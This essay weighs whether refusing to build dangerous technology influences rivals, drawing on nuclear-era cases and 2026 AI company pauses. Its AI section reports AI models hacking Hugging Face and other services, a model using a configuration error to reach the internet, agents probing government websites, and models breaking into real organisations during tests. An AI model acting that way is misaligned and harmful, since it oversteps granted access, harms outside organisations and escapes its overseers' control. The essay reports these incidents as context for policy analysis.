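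In his 1988 draft, Parfit compares such choices to standing on uneven ground, where higher ground means a better outcome. If people are in a flat valley, no one can reach higher ground alone, but trying does no harm, so each has reason to try in case the others do too. If they are on a lower peak, they could all reach a higher one together, but anyone who sets off alone makes things worse, so each needs to know what the others will do.

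If a company can easily replace an engineer, her refusal changes little apart from what she and her family would lose. A country that would be attacked if it disarmed alone would make things worse by doing so, even if disarming together with other countries would make things better. A careful AI company that fears being overtaken by a careless one believes the same about stopping work. So a person who judges actions by their results can consistently admire an engineer for resigning and oppose unilateral disarmament.

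For someone who accepts the refusal argument, the duty to refuse is the same even if a rival continues. Under Kutz's principle, a participant is likewise just as accountable when others are ready to take her place. For a consequentialist, the case for refusing is usually weaker if a rival continues, because refusing achieves less.

The fact that someone else will do the work can also make refusing easier to justify. If somebody equally able and equally careful will take the engineer's job tomorrow, nobody else is worse off because she declined it, and even a slight reason not to take part may be enough to justify refusing. The clean-hands objection then fails, because she isn't keeping her hands clean at other people's expense. A critic can't consistently claim both that her refusal will change nothing and that it will harm others. To support the second claim, he has to show that her replacement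 would do more harm than she would, or would fail to do some good that she could have done in the job.

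## Whether refusal changes what others do

A refusal does more good if it leads others to refuse too. Many people who refused to work on weapons hoped to influence colleagues, governments or rivals, and the historical record gives some idea of how often they succeeded.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. It gave the effort a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The weapon would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. None of the eight members present would recommend building it with high priority.

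They disagreed about how firmly to refuse. Oppenheimer and five others wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the bomb. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced, but they argued mainly from consequences, and thought the danger to mankind far outweighed any military advantage. In their view, American work on the bomb would not deter the Russians from building one, and if the Russians used it, the United States could reply just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They believed the United States could limit "the totality of war" by holding back and setting an example.

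The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to tell the world that starting to develop it was wrong on ethical principle, and at the same time to invite other nations to join a pledge not to. According to the main report, they wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. The refusal argument calls for an unconditional commitment from anyone who thinks the bomb evil, but only the six members who argued from consequences were unwilling to let a rival's answer decide whether to build it.

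None of the eight refused to take part in nuclear deterrence. Both groups relied on atomic bombs for retaliation, and the whole committee asked for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. Even the majority's "never" was not absolute. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified at his 1954 security clearance hearing that the advisers had told the commission theirs "could not be an unqualified and permanent opposition".

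President Truman rejected the advice on 31 January 1950. By most accounts he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told that they could, and said in that case the United States had no choice. Fermi spent part of that summer at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, helping with the calculations. The Americans tested their first full thermonuclear device in November 1952.

A group of Soviet physicists that included Andrei Sakharov began work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, before the committee met. They tested a weapon that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a much more powerful two-stage bomb in November 1955.

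Sakharov, who later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from developing the hydrogen bomb. He thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The historian David Holloway broadly agrees in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). McGeorge Bundy was more hopeful, and argued in a 1982 article, "The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb", that the United States should at least have sought an agreement not to test. Fermi and Rabi had argued along similar lines that other countries could probably detect a test without inspectors.

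Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, so his opinion of Stalin deserves more weight than Bundy's hopes. But Stalin died in March 1953, before either Soviet test, and his successors might have been more willing to bargain.

The Americans took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to their first test. If they had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then worked at the same speed, they would have been ready in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet two-stage bomb. For those six months they would have had to rely on atomic bombs, as the committee's majority had proposed. The majority was probably too optimistic about the power of example, at least while Stalin lived, but it may have been right that the United States could safely wait.

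### Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat went to work on the atomic bomb because he feared that Hitler would get one first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany had given up its own bomb project, Rotblat saw no reason to stay, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

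According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. His example had little chance to spread, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell no one why he was leaving. He and his British superior, James Chadwick, agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The project continued, and the Americans tested a bomb in July 1945.

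Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other scientists could see that Germany was losing. Rotblat talked to many of them before he said he was leaving, and again in later years. The reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

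This case is unusual because Germany had dropped out of the race. Many scientists had joined only to beat Germany to the bomb, and when that reason disappeared, they found other reasons to continue. AI developers who say they keep going only because their competitors do might also find other reasons if their competitors stopped.

Rotblat had more influence later. He moved into medical physics, organised a travelling exhibition about atomic energy, and with Bertrand Russell helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the cold war discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving Los Alamos made him a more credible campaigner, but many physicists who stayed until the end of the war campaigned too. He did not claim to be more principled than they were, and wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he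 "would not behave in the same way" if something similar happened again.

### The Göttingen Eighteen

By 1957 the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, wanted tactical nuclear weapons for his new army and had described them as little more than a development of artillery. On 12 April that year, eighteen of the country's leading nuclear scientists replied in public. They included Otto Hahn, a discoverer of nuclear fission, and the physicists Max Born and Werner Heisenberg. In the University of Göttingen's English text of *The Manifesto*, they explain that each "tactical" weapon would have much the same effect as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

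In *Göttingen Declaration*, Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957) refused to "take part in the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons", but promised to keep working on peaceful atomic energy. Their refusal did not depend on what Soviet physicists did, so as a statement about their own conduct it comes close to the refusal argument. But they did not apply it to other countries. They accepted that fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace, although they doubted that this could last, and they thought a small country like theirs would be safer without nuclear weapons. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) approved of them for protesting "without hysteria" and for not attacking nuclear warfare in general.

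In a dissertation on the signatories, Lorenz describes them as acting together but from different motives, and treats the manifesto partly as public relations for nuclear physics.

Adenauer met some of the scientists within days, but he didn't change his policy. His party won an absolute majority in September, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. The United States kept control of the warheads.

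West Germany never built a bomb of its own, but the Eighteen's refusal doesn't seem to be the reason. A government without its best nuclear scientists would certainly have found a bomb harder to build, but Adenauer had already promised his allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on German soil. His defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, did negotiate secretly with France and Italy about producing them jointly. That plan ended in 1958 because the new French leader, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew from it, not because German physicists refused to work on it.

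### The pledge against "Star Wars" money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Critics called his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) "Star Wars". In 1985 scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began asking colleagues to pledge not to seek or accept SDI money.

By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today. Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986) reports that 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed. In Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*, the organisers of a similar pledge in Britain report that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments they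 had reached signed it. About 90 scientists had joined a committee formed by supporters of SDI, according to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*.

The organisers objected to what they thought the programme would do. Kogut wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that it would make nuclear war more likely and offer "only imaginary protection" from it. But the pledge, reproduced by APS, the American physicists' society, gives a reason closer to complicity. Any scientist who took the money would lend a university's name to a dubious programme while its managers wanted prestigious names to impress Congress.

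This was a shrewd answer to the excuse that someone else will do it, because the Pentagon could replace the signatories' labour more easily than the approval of the country's leading physicists, who included 21 Nobel laureates. The Pentagon had plenty of other researchers to choose from. Its SDI office told the Los Angeles Times that it had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could fund only a tenth of them.

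The office's chief scientist, James Ionson, said that the pledge would have no impact because most signatories worked in fields that SDI did not need. He had an obvious motive to say so, but if he was right, many of them had given up money they were unlikely to be offered. One of the organisers, Lisbeth Gronlund, expected some effect but conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it". In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, an engineer who shared the boycotters' worries about SDI, urged extreme caution about restricting university research and pressuring colleagues.

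Congress kept funding SDI, though at less than Reagan asked for, and the Clinton administration closed the programme in 1993. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and several of the most ambitious weapons had fallen short of their designers' hopes. The boycott may have encouraged sceptics in Congress, but its effect is hard to separate from those other causes. Scientists who examined the technology may have damaged the programme more than the boycott did. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel that included scientists from weapons laboratories concluded that it would take at least ten years of research just to learn whether beam weapons could work.

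### The dispute over the INF Treaty

The largest protests of the 1980s were against the American cruise and Pershing II missiles that Nato planned to station in western Europe. Nato presented the missiles as a response to the SS-20, a Soviet missile that could hit any city there. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

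Defenders of Western policy say that firmness produced the treaty. Reagan had offered in 1981 to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and Soviet leaders refused. They walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983, came back in 1985, and finally accepted nearly the same terms. Gorbachev later compared the Pershing missiles to a pistol held to his country's head. If Nato had given in to the protesters, it would have had no such missiles to trade. Jeffrey Herf's *War by Other Means* (1991) defends this view in detail.

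Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives the protesters much more credit in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003). Reagan came into office with little interest in arms control, and public pressure in Europe helps explain why he made the offer at all. Gorbachev also listened to peace campaigners and to scientists from groups such as Pugwash. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1991 that Western strength can't by itself explain why Soviet policy changed, and he put more weight on Gorbachev's new ideas about security.

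The protesters probably helped bring about the offer, and the missiles gave Gorbachev something to gain by accepting it. But under his predecessors the same mixture of protest and firmness had led only to the walkout, so neither side can credit its own method for the treaty. Since Nato did deploy the missiles, the treaty also doesn't show what would have happened if Nato had refused.

Two smaller episodes come closer to testing that. In June 1984 the Dutch government, under heavy pressure from protesters, put off a decision on its share of the cruise missiles. It would accept them only if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s in November 1985. Nato counted 441, and the Dutch agreed to take the missiles, although Gorbachev said that the number facing Europe had come back down. Gorbachev took a bolder step in August 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States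 to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union started again in February 1987.

### The AI pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. Until November, they did so only after their own models had broken into systems or bypassed restrictions, not because they refused on principle to build dangerous AI.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training after its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services in July. Its largest planned training runs stayed on hold for longer. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press also linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI then had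 teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

At the end of August, Anthropic announced in a post called "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It did this because its own models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, not because OpenAI had also paused some training that month. When OpenAI paused for 11 days in September, Anthropic did not hold back, and released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, in the middle of the pause.

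Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced on 30 November, was a postponement rather than a refusal. Anthropic did not wait for its competitors to agree, but it planned to start training in January if its security had improved enough by then. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company mainly wanted time to protect its next model from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Dario Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

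Anthropic seems to have made serious use of the time. It moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post does accept that something moved, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October. The undisclosed dates matter for influence as well as trust, since a rival who can't verify a pause has less reason to match it.

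No rival seems to have done so by early December. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement that, according to UA.News, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Those limits would apply to a system nobody has built yet, and the statement did not commit OpenAI to delay any training.

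### Rivals' response to the pledge on outside evaluators

Amodei's September pledge to let outside evaluators into Anthropic had a clearer effect. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other. Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what such a promise should require in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings.

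Anthropic began to keep its promise on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions, and METR can object to the redactions in public. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

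OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with four evaluators, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes this but argues that it falls well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators get short projects on agreed subjects. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has six weeks. They have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also thought the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they needed to, when Altman had already promised it.

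Anthropic's example probably explains why Altman made his promise on the same day as Amodei, but its role in the November agreements is less clear. OpenAI presented those agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement the companies had signed at the end of September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Letting evaluators in is also a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping work, so rivals' willingness to copy it is weak evidence that they would copy a pause.

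### Slowing a follower without persuading it

A leader that slows down may also slow a rival that depends on its work, even if the rival hasn't agreed to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from them. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and use methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back their new models for six months longer, Chinese companies would have about six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

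If this is right, American companies could slow down considerably before China overtook them. But they would have to do it together, because if only one stopped, its Chinese competitors could still follow the others. The argument also applies only to a rival that is behind and copying. Soviet physicists worked out their two-stage hydrogen bomb largely for themselves, so American restraint in 1950 would probably have delayed them less than similar restraint would delay Chinese AI companies now.

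### How much so few cases can show

| Case | What they refused or gave up | Main reason | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | An all-out effort to build it | Danger to mankind; two members also called it evil | Truman overruled the advisers; Soviet work continued |
| Rotblat, 1944 | Further work on the atomic bomb | Germany had no bomb project left | No other scientist left on moral grounds |
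| Göttingen Eighteen, 1957 | Any work on nuclear weapons | The weapons' effects and the country's safety | West Germany sought nuclear-capable weapons but built no bomb |
| SDI pledge, 1985–86 | SDI research money | The programme was unworkable and dangerous | Others applied for the money; Congress gave less than Reagan wanted |
| Protests against Nato missiles, 1980s | New missiles in western Europe | Mainly survival | Nato deployed them; both sides scrapped theirs after 1987 |
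| OpenAI and Anthropic pauses, summer and autumn 2026 | Some training and testing | Security, after incidents | No company paused to match another |
| Anthropic evaluators, 2026 | Some secrecy | Public accountability | OpenAI promised the same, then gave less |
| Anthropic training delay, November 2026 | At least six weeks of pretraining | Better security and alignment | No matching delay by early December |

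No rival in these cases clearly stopped dangerous work because someone else had refused to do it. If a refusal led a rival to stop half the time, the chance of six failures in a row would be under 2 per cent. If it did so one time in ten, the chance would be about 53 per cent (0.9<sup>6</sup>). A run of failures like this would therefore count heavily against the view that refusal usually works, but hardly at all against the view that it is worth trying because it might.

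Even this overstates what we can learn from the cases, because several of them did not test how a rival would respond to restraint. Truman did not hold back, so Stalin had no restraint to match. Rotblat could not tell anyone why he had left. The Göttingen scientists and the American physicists were trying to influence their own governments, not Moscow. The AI delay was only days old in early December, and a rival might take months to respond.

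In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for an agreement, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Bush was giving up weapons for which his forces had little remaining use, and he kept thousands of others, so he did not take the risk that unilateralists ask Britain to take. President Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme.
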